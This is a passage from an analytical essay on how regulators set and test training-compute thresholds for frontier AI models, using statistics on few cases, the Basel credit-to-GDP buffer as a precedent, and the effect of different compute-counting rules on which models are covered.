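A threshold on any of the four measures sorts the first six generations perfectly if it falls between the third and the fourth. A threshold on the developer's electricity bill or number of employees would do the same if those rose every year. An irrelevant measure that ranks models at random has a one in 20 chance of sorting them perfectly, but one that rises steadily always does.

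Measures that follow the same trend are a harder problem than overfitting by search. An analyst could choose the number of employees as the measure in advance, test nothing else and still get a perfect result, with no search to correct for. More generations wouldn't help if they followed the same trend, because all of these measures would still fit equally well, even with 60 generations.

The seventh generation breaks the trend. Its developer gets the same dangerous abilities from a small model trained on a lot of data. Thresholds on compute and parameters miss this model, while those on tokens and the date catch it. A threshold on training cost would probably miss it too, since cost mostly follows compute.

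The token threshold's success here is only weak evidence that tokens are the better measure. If the new method had needed less data and more compute, the token threshold would have failed and the compute threshold would have worked. The release-date threshold works only because every new model is recent, and it would also flag every harmless model released from that date on.

GPT-5 was a real case of this kind, since it overtook GPT-4.5 with probably less training compute. Researchers don't always have to wait for such a surprise, because they can compare models of different sizes that one company released at about the same time, which keeps the date and the methods nearly constant. Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B are one such pair, but Meta trained them on almost the same number of tokens, so researchers can't tell from them whether parameters or compute made the difference. Researchers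 can separate the two in scaling experiments by varying the amount of data and the size of the model independently, but those experiments measure prediction error, not danger.

### Choosing the measure in advance

The simplest protection against a search is to choose the rule before looking at the results. Altman (1991) recommended this for medical data in *Categorising continuous variables*. He considered it reasonable, for example, to divide patients into three equal-sized groups, because researchers can choose this without examining the data. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* likewise explains that splitting patients at the median, or at another percentile chosen beforehand, doesn't bias the result.

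For AI, the choice of measure has to come from a causal argument for why more of the measured quantity should make a model more capable or dangerous. This is the only remedy that also helps when measures rise together, because it gives a reason to prefer compute to the number of employees. Scaling laws provide such an argument for compute, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the thresholds as relying on them. Researchers established those laws partly by experiment, so the case for compute doesn't depend on a possibly coincidental correlation across six model generations.

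The same paper, written in early 2025, notes that no known model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Whoever chose that threshold in 2023 therefore couldn't have compared known models above and below it. This protects the threshold from overfitting, but it also means no past case supported it.

A causal argument usually justifies a measure without giving a threshold value. Scaling laws are a reason to use compute, but they don't show whether the threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26. An argument can also stop applying over time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses pre-training compute, an early regulatory metric, as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, and warns that a metric that works today may not work as well in a year. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that they would probably have given the European Commission different recommendations if they had written their study a year earlier.

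It is also hard to choose a measure for AI without having seen the data. Everyone who proposed compute thresholds in 2023 knew that GPT-4 was very large and very capable. Their argument for these thresholds may be right, but GPT-4 isn't an independent test of it.

### Correcting for the number tried

If the analyst has already tried several measures, the simplest correction is to multiply the P-value by the number tried. With six generations, no measure can then reach 0.05, because even a perfect ranking has an uncorrected P-value of 1/20, or 0.05. The corrected value is 0.10 after trying two measures and 1 after trying 20. To reach 0.05 after trying 20 measures, the best one would have to sort at least 11 generations without a mistake.

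This correction is too strict when the measures are similar, because 20 ways of measuring compute offer far fewer chances of a lucky fit than 20 unrelated measures. The econometrician White developed a method that accounts for this similarity, the "reality check", which is a test of whether the best of many forecasting models is really better than a simple benchmark.

The analyst first calculates each model's average advantage over the benchmark and notes the largest. A computer then draws many new samples from the original data and recalculates every model's advantage in each one. It subtracts each model's original advantage, to simulate what would happen if no model truly beat the benchmark, and records the largest result in each sample. If these results often match or exceed the winner's original advantage, the winner was probably lucky. Similar models do well or badly in the same samples,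 so adding another near-copy hardly changes the result.

White proved that the method works as the amount of data approaches infinity, so it suits fields with long records. Sullivan, Timmermann and White used it in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* to test stock-trading rules on 100 years of daily prices, roughly 25,000 trading days. Six model generations are far too few, because a rule that sorts all six correctly will also sort every new sample correctly when each sample is drawn from the same six cases. The resampling would therefore show no uncertainty about the rule's error rate.

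The reality check also needs a benchmark, and for AI a natural choice is the release date. If a measure can't outperform release date, there is no evidence that it tracks anything except time. In the invented example, no measure could do better than release date on the first six generations, because the date already sorts them perfectly.

### Publishing every measure tried

Nobody can correct for a search without knowing how large it was, so analysts should publish every measure, threshold value, list of models and definition of danger they tried. White notes that correcting for other people's searches also requires their results.

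In practice the record will be incomplete. Altman complained that many medical papers don't explain their choice of cutpoint, and he suspected that many had used the "optimal" method without declaring it. Legislative negotiations are worse. If someone suggests a measure in a meeting and then drops it because it would exclude GPT-4, the final law won't show that it was considered. Public consultations help, since anyone can compare the Commission's draft figure of 10^22 with the final 10^23.

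### Have regulators searched?

There is no public record of any regulator testing many measures on past models and adopting the one that fitted best. Published comparisons rely mostly on argument rather than tests on past models. Heim and Koessler rated their 11 measures without fitting any of them to cases of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares measures by their strengths and weaknesses. Its objections to compute are that models for different kinds of data use very different amounts of it, and that it doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. The report concludes that compute shouldn't be used alone but may be the most attractive of the cost-related measures.

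Legislators may have fitted the EU's 10^25 threshold more crudely. If they chose it to cover the leading models of the time, as Erben and colleagues also think likely, they fitted it to perhaps two models. Erben and colleagues found no clear answer to where the threshold should be, and recommended 10^26 partly because 10^25 would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk.

The EU has never published a derivation of its threshold, so the lack of a record doesn't prove that nobody searched. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that it hadn't committed to doing so. If officials do revise it, they may be more tempted to search, because they will have many more models to compare than the negotiators had in 2023.

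## What can be checked with few cases?

A regulator who has chosen compute for a good causal reason still has to choose a threshold. A few simple checks show how much past models can narrow that choice. Each check requires labeling every past model as either "safe" or "needed oversight". The labels in the examples below are assumptions, because nobody has established which past models were dangerous.

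### How wide the gap is

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If GPT-3 was safe and GPT-4 needed oversight, every threshold between those two figures sorts the models correctly, and the top of that range is about 67 times the bottom.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 falls inside the range, as does 10^24, where the moratorium Miotti and Wasil proposed in 2023 would start. The American threshold of 10^26 falls outside it because it would miss GPT-4. Two models are therefore enough to rule out some thresholds, but not to choose between 10^25 and 10^24.

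More models narrow the range only if they fall inside it. Ten more safe models smaller than GPT-3 would not narrow it at all. The most useful extra case would be a model at about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute and an eighth of GPT-4's. Whichever label it received, the range would shrink to a factor of about eight. A second well-placed model would cut it to a factor of three, and a third to less than two.

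Kumar and Manning give a 2023 count of 19 models above 10^24 FLOP, four of them above 10^25, which leaves 15 mid-sized models between the two. No one has carefully judged whether each of these 15 needed oversight. Evaluators could probably learn more about a danger line by testing a few of them than by waiting for the next very large model.

This assumes that danger begins at a single amount of compute. If one of the 15 models turned out to be dangerous and a larger one safe, no compute threshold would sort them all correctly, and learning that would matter more to the regulator than where to set the threshold. The ends of the range are also uncertain. Epoch AI's grade for its GPT-4 estimate allows a tenfold error in either direction, so the range could be as narrow as sevenfold or as wide as 670-fold.

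### Leaving out one model at a time

A regulator who has to pick one value from the range needs a rule for picking it. One simple rule is to take the geometric midpoint between the largest safe model and the smallest model that needed oversight:

threshold = √(largest safe × smallest flagged)

For GPT-3 and GPT-4, this gives a threshold of about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding a third model that needed oversight, xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, doesn't change the threshold, because GPT-4 is still the smallest model that needed oversight.

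An analyst can test how much the threshold depends on each model by removing one model at a time, recalculating the threshold and checking whether it classifies the removed model correctly. Statisticians call this leave-one-out testing.

| Model removed | New threshold | Classification of the removed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | – |
| Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Correct |
| GPT-4 | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | Correct |
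| GPT-3 | None, because no safe model remains | Can't be scored |

In leave-one-out testing, the rule gets both scorable cases right, but removing GPT-4 makes the threshold five times as high. The test is more useful here for revealing that instability than for its score. GPT-3 and GPT-4 alone determine the threshold, and Grok 4 has no effect on it.

The score also depends on which models the analyst includes. If the analyst adds an older safe model at 2 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 can be left out and scored against a threshold set from the remaining models. That threshold drops to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-3 counts as a false alarm.

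Changing one model's label can affect the result more than removing a model. If GPT-4 is labelled safe, the midpoint between it and Grok 4 is 10^26 FLOP, which is the American threshold and 40 times the original result. In 2024, when no model had officially been reported above 10^26, Heim and Koessler similarly argued that a regulator should choose 10^25 if it has concluded that models like GPT-4 need regulation, and 10^26 if it believes that no existing model has worrying capabilities. On this view, the choice between the two thresholds depends mostly on whether GPT-4 needs regulation, and tests on GPT-4 would do more to settle that than any analysis of compute.

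Closely related models can make a threshold look more stable than it is. If the sample included several versions of GPT-4 with about the same compute, removing any one of them would barely move the threshold. Since models from one developer aren't independent cases, an analyst should leave out a whole family or generation at a time.

### Testing forward in time

A threshold has to work on models that don't exist yet, so the most relevant test is to choose it using models up to some date, freeze it, and score it on the next generation. The analyst can then add that generation to the sample, choose a new threshold, and score it on the following generation.

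Many statistical tests set aside a random share of the cases for checking the result. This makes the test too easy when models grow every year. If the analyst chooses the threshold using models from 2020, 2022 and 2024 and tests it on models from 2021 and 2023, each test model falls between models the analyst has already seen, so any measure that rises steadily will do well. With a random split, the analyst also uses knowledge of 2024 methods to choose a rule for 2021, which no regulator could have done.

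Forward tests can also be too easy. In the invented series of seven generations, an analyst working after the fourth would put the compute threshold at about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The fifth and sixth are dangerous and larger than any earlier generation, so the threshold catches both, as would almost any threshold on a rising measure. It fails only on the seventh, which used less compute. A useful forward test has to include smaller models released after the cutoff date as well as the largest ones.

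The two main legal thresholds can be roughly scored this way. The US adopted 10^26 in 2023 and the EU adopted 10^25 in 2024, so models from 2025 are a fair test of both. The table covers the three 2025 models with a safety judgment and some compute information. Precautionary safeguards by a developer count as a sign that the model needed oversight.

| Model | Assumed label | Result at 10^25 | Result at 10^26 |
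|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Safe | False alarm | Correct, if the estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is right |
| Claude Opus 4 | Needed oversight | Correct | Correct, if the estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP is right |
| GPT-5 | Needed oversight | Correct, if OpenAI used more than 10^25 FLOP | Miss, if it used less than GPT-4.5's estimated compute |

Each threshold classifies at most two of the three cases correctly. The lower one produces a false alarm and the higher one misses a case, so the choice between them depends on which error is worse.

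Many models also crossed the lower threshold earlier, and each could have been a false alarm. Kumar and Manning cite an Epoch AI count of 24 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, months before Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. If a model counts as safe unless its developer declared otherwise, 10^25 was a poor threshold for identifying dangerous models over that period. But the EU chose it mainly to identify frontier models, and for that purpose flagging those 24 wasn't necessarily a mistake.

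Testing forecasts on past years can be an easier test than researchers intend. Kumar and Manning checked their model of how many AI systems would exceed each threshold by "retrodicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023. The true counts fell inside all 24 of their 90% ranges, which they considered strong evidence for their forecasts. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the test years. Some of the successes were also trivial, such as predicting that no AI system would exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2020.

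The April 2025 forecasts are a better test because nobody knew the outcomes yet. The forecast ranges for the end of 2025 were 32 to 64 models above 10^25 FLOP and three to 11 above 10^26. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list already had 33 models above the lower threshold, and at least three are now known or estimated to have exceeded the higher one. Both counts are consistent with the forecasts, though secrecy means the true numbers could be higher.

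### When a threshold has missed nothing

If a regulator tests a threshold on several dangerous models and it catches every one, its true miss rate could still be high, because a poor threshold can catch them all by chance.

If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n independent dangerous models in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

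p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For larger samples this limit is close to 3/n. The table also gives the limit if the threshold has missed one model.

| Independent dangerous models | Upper limit with no misses | Upper limit with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 30 | 10% | 15% |

A threshold that catches all five dangerous models in a sample could still miss almost half of all dangerous models. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate down to 5%, a regulator would need a sample of 59 dangerous models with no misses.

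Only dangerous models count towards n, because a miss is a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Harmless models can help to measure only the false alarm rate, so the sample for AI is even smaller than the number of models.

Related models weaken the result further. Thirty models from six families might provide only as much evidence as about seven independent cases, which would raise the upper limit from 10% to 35%. The formula also assumes that someone looked for dangerous models below the threshold and that the regulator chose the threshold before seeing these models. A threshold found by searching needs the wider limits that allow for the search.

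### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian estimate combines the data with a prior, which is what the analyst believed beforehand. With few cases, the prior has a large effect on the answer. The analyst's belief affects the decision whether or not it is written down, and writing it down at least lets other people argue with it.

One convenient way to write a prior for the miss rate is as a number of imaginary past cases, with a misses and b catches. After n real dangerous models with m misses, the estimated miss rate is:

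(a + m) / (a + b + n)

The table compares three analysts who see the same results, in which the threshold misses nothing.

| Prior | Estimate before any data | After 5 models | After 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist: 1 miss and 9 catches | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Undecided: 1 miss and 1 catch | 50% | 14% | 1% |
| Sceptic: 5 misses and 5 catches | 50% | 33% | 5% |

After five models, the sceptic's estimate is five times the optimist's. After 100, both would probably accept the threshold. The undecided analyst and the sceptic start with the same estimate, but the sceptic needs more evidence to give it up.

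The prior matters just as much for the location of the threshold. Suppose again that GPT-3 was safe, GPT-4 was dangerous and danger begins at some amount of training compute between theirs. If every tenfold increase in compute is equally likely to contain that point, there is an 83% chance that it lies below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would then probably miss some dangerous models. If equal increments of compute are equally likely to contain it, the chance is only 49%.

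Both assumptions sound neutral, and we can't choose between them using the two models alone. The first seems more natural because capability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute. A regulator could defend that argument in public, but it rests on scaling laws rather than on the two cases.

### A precedent in banking

Bank regulators faced a similar problem after the financial crisis of 2007–08. They wanted banks to build up extra capital (money from shareholders that absorbs losses) during dangerous credit booms, so they needed a measure of danger and a threshold for it. Banking crises are rare and often come in clusters.

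The Basel III banking rules include a "countercyclical capital buffer" of up to 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) ties the buffer's starting point to the credit-to-GDP gap. To calculate the gap, a country's authorities divide the total debt of households and businesses by GDP, then subtract the long-term trend of that ratio. If debt is 130% of GDP and the trend is 124%, the gap is six percentage points.

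The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of two points and reaches its maximum at ten points. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of six points therefore gives a buffer of 1.25%.

The Committee relied on a study that compared many measures, including GDP growth, property prices, share prices, bank profits and the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. The credit gap performed best. Property and share prices tended to fall back towards their trends too long before a crisis, and bank profits worked well in a few cases and poorly in the others. Choosing the best of many measures risks overfitting, although economists also had a causal argument for credit. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, made a similar comparison using more than 40 crises in 36 countries and also found that the credit gap gave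 the best early warning.

The Committee set out three criteria before explaining its numbers. The lower threshold had to be low enough for the gap to cross it at least two to three years before a crisis, because banks get a year to raise the capital. It also had to be high enough to require nothing in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before a major crisis. The Committee then looked at the gap before 24 crises in 20 countries, classing nine of the crises as very severe, and concluded that a lower threshold of two points and an upper threshold of ten met the criteria.

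A leave-one-out test on the Committee's figures shows that the lower threshold depended heavily on Britain. Three years before the crisis of 2007, the British gap averaged 2.9 points, the lowest of the nine severe cases. The next lowest was the American gap, at 7.7. Without Britain, a threshold of almost seven points would have given three years' warning of every severe crisis, although it would have missed some milder ones, such as Spain's in 1993. The upper threshold depended less on Britain. The British gap peaked at 10.9 points before the crisis and the American gap at 11.9, so removing Britain would have raised the highest workable value by only one point.

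With the chosen thresholds, the gap gave warning of all nine severe crises. Even if the thresholds had been chosen in advance, nine successes would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence. The nine crises also weren't independent, since four belonged to the global crisis of 2007–08 and three to the Nordic banking crises of 1990–91. Counting each group as one case leaves four cases and raises the limit to 53%.

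The record was less consistent across all 24 crises. In four of them, the gap's yearly average stayed below two points throughout the three years before the crisis. The Committee attributed three of these four, in Switzerland, Germany and Japan, to banks' exposure abroad, which a measure of domestic debt could easily miss.

The gap also sometimes gave warnings in what the Committee called normal times. It would have required German banks to hold extra capital in the late 1990s, when no full crisis followed. The Committee pointed out that these banks came under severe strain soon afterwards. That defence may be fair, but it also shows how people can reclassify a false alarm as a near success in hindsight.

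Credit measures had passed one forward test by then. In *Assessing the risk of banking crises*, Borio and Drehmann (2009) took indicators from their earlier research, added property prices, and checked them against the crisis that had just begun. The indicators were "fairly successful" for several countries, including the United States. This result supports using credit as a measure more than it supports the numbers two and ten, because the Committee used the same crisis to choose those numbers.

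### What the gap looked like at the time

A rule can fit past crises well and still be hard to use, because officials don't have the figures that historians will have later. Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) examined this with American data in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. They used 63 successive versions of the official statistics to calculate the credit-to-GDP gap that officials would have seen each quarter, then compared it with the gap calculated from all the data up to the end of 2010.

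The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. With most methods of calculating the trend, the early and final gaps had opposite signs 25% to 40% of the time. The trend method that Basel uses tracked the final gap more closely than most. Corrections to the official statistics explained little of the revisions. The main cause was the trend, because it is hard to tell whether the latest rise in debt is a temporary boom or part of a lasting change until several more years of data arrive.

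The Basel trend comes from a standard technique called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. It picks the line μ that minimises:

Σ(c_t − μ_t)² + λ × Σ[(μ_{t+1} − μ_t) − (μ_t − μ_{t−1})]²

Here c is the debt ratio in each quarter. The first sum penalises distance from the data and the second penalises bends in the line. Basel sets λ at 400,000, which makes the line very smooth. Data on both sides constrain the line in the middle of a long series, but there is data on only one side at the end, where officials have to make their decision.

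To see how this would affect policy, Edge and Meisenzahl assumed that regulators would act whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its historical range. Under every trend method tested, at most 40% of the quarters that looked excessive at the time still looked excessive in the final data. Under several methods, regulators would have required extra capital between 2001 and 2003, just after a recession, although the final data showed no excess.

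They also estimated the cost of acting on those signals. In the second quarter of 2003, the banks' capital shortfall would have been between $1.1 billion and $67.3 billion, depending on the size of the buffer and how much spare capital banks wanted. If banks lend an estimated $1.86 less for every dollar of missing capital, the largest shortfall would have reduced lending by about $125 billion.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the gap to measure excess debt, but it does less damage to the gap's record as a warning of crises. The Committee calculated each past gap using a trend based only on earlier data, so its results for the 24 crises don't depend on later data. A real-time gap could differ greatly from the final one and still predict crises. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* later accepted that many criticisms of the gap had merit, including some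 about measurement, but still defended it as a robust single indicator across many countries and crises.

A forward test that covers one crisis can reward a model simply for predicting crises often. *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England discussion paper, reports that up to 90% of a different forecasting model's crisis predictions were wrong from 1981 to 2005, the period used to build it. The model's results after 2005 were much better, but the paper attributes the improvement to how unusual those years were, and tests suggested that some of the relationships in the model had changed.

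The Basel Committee intended the gap to be only one guide to setting the buffer. It warned that the guide "does not always work well in all jurisdictions at all times" and told national authorities to use other information as well and explain their decisions. Drehmann and colleagues found that every indicator they tried gave some false signals.

Many regulators have since moved further from the original design. The BIS's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates* reports that a growing number of countries now require some buffer even when risks are neither high nor low. The Basel Committee published a report on the practice in November 2024, according to A&O Shearman's *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision Publishes Report on Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2024). Under such a rule, banks hold some extra capital even if the indicator fails to give a warning.

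In 2010, the Basel Committee had decades of official statistics and could take its list of crises largely from published research by economists outside the banks, but AI regulators have no such statistics or research.

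## Does the way compute is counted change who is covered?

Training compute has no published accounting standard like the one statistics offices follow for GDP, which bank regulators can rely on when they calculate a credit-to-GDP gap. A developer can count only the main training run, add the training that comes after it, or add the compute used to generate training data, and each choice gives the same model a different total.

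The European Commission uses two definitions of training compute in one document. For its 10^23 FLOP criterion, a developer counts only the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the compute used to generate training data. A model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and 2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate its training data counts as 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the first definition and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the second.

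### What each set of rules includes

The table compares the Commission's rules for the 10^25 threshold with three other sources: the study Erben and colleagues wrote for the Commission's research service; *Measuring Training Compute*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers; and California's law, as summarised in Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's amended law follows California's definition, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

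| Does it count? | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | California (Orrick) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, unless the data is public | Only if the data depends on the model's current state | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | No | No, but running it can count | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
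| Discarded training runs | No | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Models merged into one | Yes, all of them | Depends on the method | Yes, if trained further together | Not mentioned |
| Low-precision operations | Yes, equally | Yes, equally | Yes, equally | Integer and floating-point operations both count |
| Parameters a model doesn't use for a token | No, because only operations performed count | No | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

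The rules that mention discarded runs all exclude them, although these runs can use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu point out that developers also use compute on experiments and on models they never release, so developing a model takes much more compute than its final run. But a failed experiment may help every later model, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. The Commission does count compute used to generate data that is later discarded. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

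There is also agreement on number formats. Storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 roughly doubles a chip's speed. Erben and colleagues report that precision makes little difference to capability when the total number of operations is the same. The format still matters when estimating compute from hardware, because using the chip's 16-bit top speed for an 8-bit run would roughly halve the estimate.

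Erben and colleagues depart from this principle for models with one-bit parameters. They suggest that the 6 in the usual formula, 6 × P × D, could fall to 0.16, which would reduce a total of 10^26 FLOP to 2.7 × 10^24. They calculated 0.16 from the operations' energy use, but an addition counts as one operation however little energy it uses.

The main disagreement is about synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This rule excludes the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare such data to text written by people, and they don't want to treat a company that generates data differently from one that buys it. The Commission instead followed the AI Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

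For most language models, including the compute used to generate training data makes a modest difference. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating synthetic data for Phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, and calls that a relatively extreme case. The difference can be far larger when a model learns from its own attempts. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the training step would leave out more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count both steps because the games depended on how well the model played at the time.

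In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, the student of a 10^26 FLOP teacher would need only 3 × 10^24 FLOP, below both the EU and US thresholds. DistilBERT is an early and small model, so the ratio may differ for frontier models.

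According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the version of New York's law signed in December 2025 also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Cooley reports that the amended version removed this provision, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute. The compute threshold stayed at 10^26, but a distilled model covered by the first version could fall outside the amended law, which takes effect in January 2027.

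For merged models, the counting rules can give totals that differ by a factor of ten. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission would add up their training compute and get 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model's compute, 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that combining the models creates capabilities that none of them had.

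Confusing total with active parameters can cause an even larger error. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token. Its training compute is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP if calculated from active parameters, but using the total would give 9.3 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The lower figure is right, since a parameter that the model doesn't use for a token adds almost no arithmetic. The Commission's short formula refers to total parameters only for dense models.

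These differences also affect research on thresholds. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training compute but leaves out synthetic data generation, so anyone who tests the EU threshold with its figures uses a narrower measure than the law does. Developers may also adapt to a law's definition, which would make past totals a less reliable guide to future ones.

### When post-training stopped being small

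In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute. They saw no empirical basis for adding anything else, because scaling laws describe how performance depends on pre-training compute. They also considered it impractical to measure a model again every time someone fine-tuned it. Finally, they argued that fine-tuning added little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used for pre-training. The highest percentage they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model.

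This advice was sensible given the evidence they had. Erben and colleagues later estimated that one stage of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 1% of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta used for pre-training. Leaving out such a small share would be unlikely to change which models a law covered.

Reasoning models changed this, because developers train them with much more reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of DeepSeek-R1's total compute, equal to 25% of its pre-training compute. Epoch AI's figure for reinforcement learning in a related model is slightly lower, at 20% of pre-training compute. Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If reasoning training started at 10% of pre-training compute and grew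 tenfold every four months, it would catch up in about five months. In September 2025, Epoch AI did not expect reasoning training to keep growing this fast for much more than a year.

Heim also co-wrote the 2025 study that reversed the advice about a year later. In it, Erben and colleagues recommended counting, by default, all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the final model.

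Whether post-training compute is counted matters for more models when post-training is larger relative to pre-training. If post-training adds 1%, the choice affects only models with between 9.9 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of pre-training. The range starts at 8.8 × 10^24 if post-training adds 14%, at 8 × 10^24 if it adds 25%, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, and at 5 × 10^24 if it uses as much compute as pre-training.

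To reduce paperwork, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks about them. Post-training for DeepSeek-R1, the case that prompted this new advice, used about that share, so a slightly smaller reinforcement learning stage could have gone untracked.

Heim and Koessler's point about scaling laws also still applies. An operation used for reasoning training can improve a model far more than one used for pre-training. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%, partly because o1-high also spent longer on each answer. A developer that counted all training compute would report a total at most 10% higher for a much more capable model.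 Including post-training makes the count more complete, but it doesn't restore the old relationship between compute and capability.

### How accurate the count can be

Even with an agreed definition, developers can only estimate the total. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. A reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore mean an actual total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. Only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10^24 puts a model clearly under the threshold. The Commission also asks for two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30% margin supports.

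Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and parameter-based estimates for 23 models and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. One reason is that developers often save memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The parameter-based formula leaves out these extra operations, and both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude them. Outsiders also have to guess the chips' utilisation, which typically ranges from 20% to 60%.

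The formula can be quite accurate when a developer publishes the inputs. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, while a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25.

Erben and colleagues recommend making both kinds of estimate and averaging them. The main text of their study uses the geometric mean, but the annex uses the harmonic mean. If the two estimates for a model were 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean would be 1.006 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold, and the harmonic mean would be 9.92 × 10^24, which is below it.

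### Which models change sides

A regulator can test how much the counting method affects coverage by calculating each model's lowest and highest compute totals under the plausible definitions, allowing for estimation error, and counting the models that could fall on either side of the threshold. These two totals are enough because most of the disputed items only add compute. If both are on the same side, every definition in between gives the same result.

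The table applies this test to four models. The lowest count includes only the main training run. The highest adds 25% for post-training, as for DeepSeek-R1, and 25% for synthetic data, as for Phi-4. These additions are assumptions and are probably too high for the older models. The estimation error is a factor of 1.4 for the three models with published parameter and token counts. For GPT-4 it is a factor of ten, in line with the grade Epoch AI gives its estimate.

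| Model | Lowest count | Highest count | Range with estimation error | Could change sides at 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 1.03 × 10^25 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 2.7 × 10^25 to 8.0 × 10^25 | No |

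Three of the four models could fall on either side of the threshold. The definition alone can move GLM-5 and Qwen-2.5 72B across it, so a better legal definition would help with those two. GPT-4 is above the threshold under every definition, and its position is uncertain only because OpenAI didn't publish the inputs to the calculation, so resolving this would require disclosure.

I chose these models because they are close to the threshold, so the result of three out of four can't be generalized to other models. With the same assumptions, the way compute is counted can move a model with published inputs across the threshold only if its main run used between about 4.8 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Llama 3 8B, at 7.2 × 10^23, would need a count 14 times as high to reach the threshold, and ordinary disputes about fine-tuning or synthetic data don't change the count that much.

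The number of models near the threshold can still be large compared with the number above it. Kumar and Manning counted 15 models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP in 2023. If these were evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, a definition that raised every model's compute total by 50% would push two or three of them over the threshold, and the law would cover six or seven models instead of four.

The range also widens as post-training grows. If post-training used as much compute as the main run, and synthetic data still added 25%, the range would start at about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just above Kimi K2.

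### When another company modifies the model

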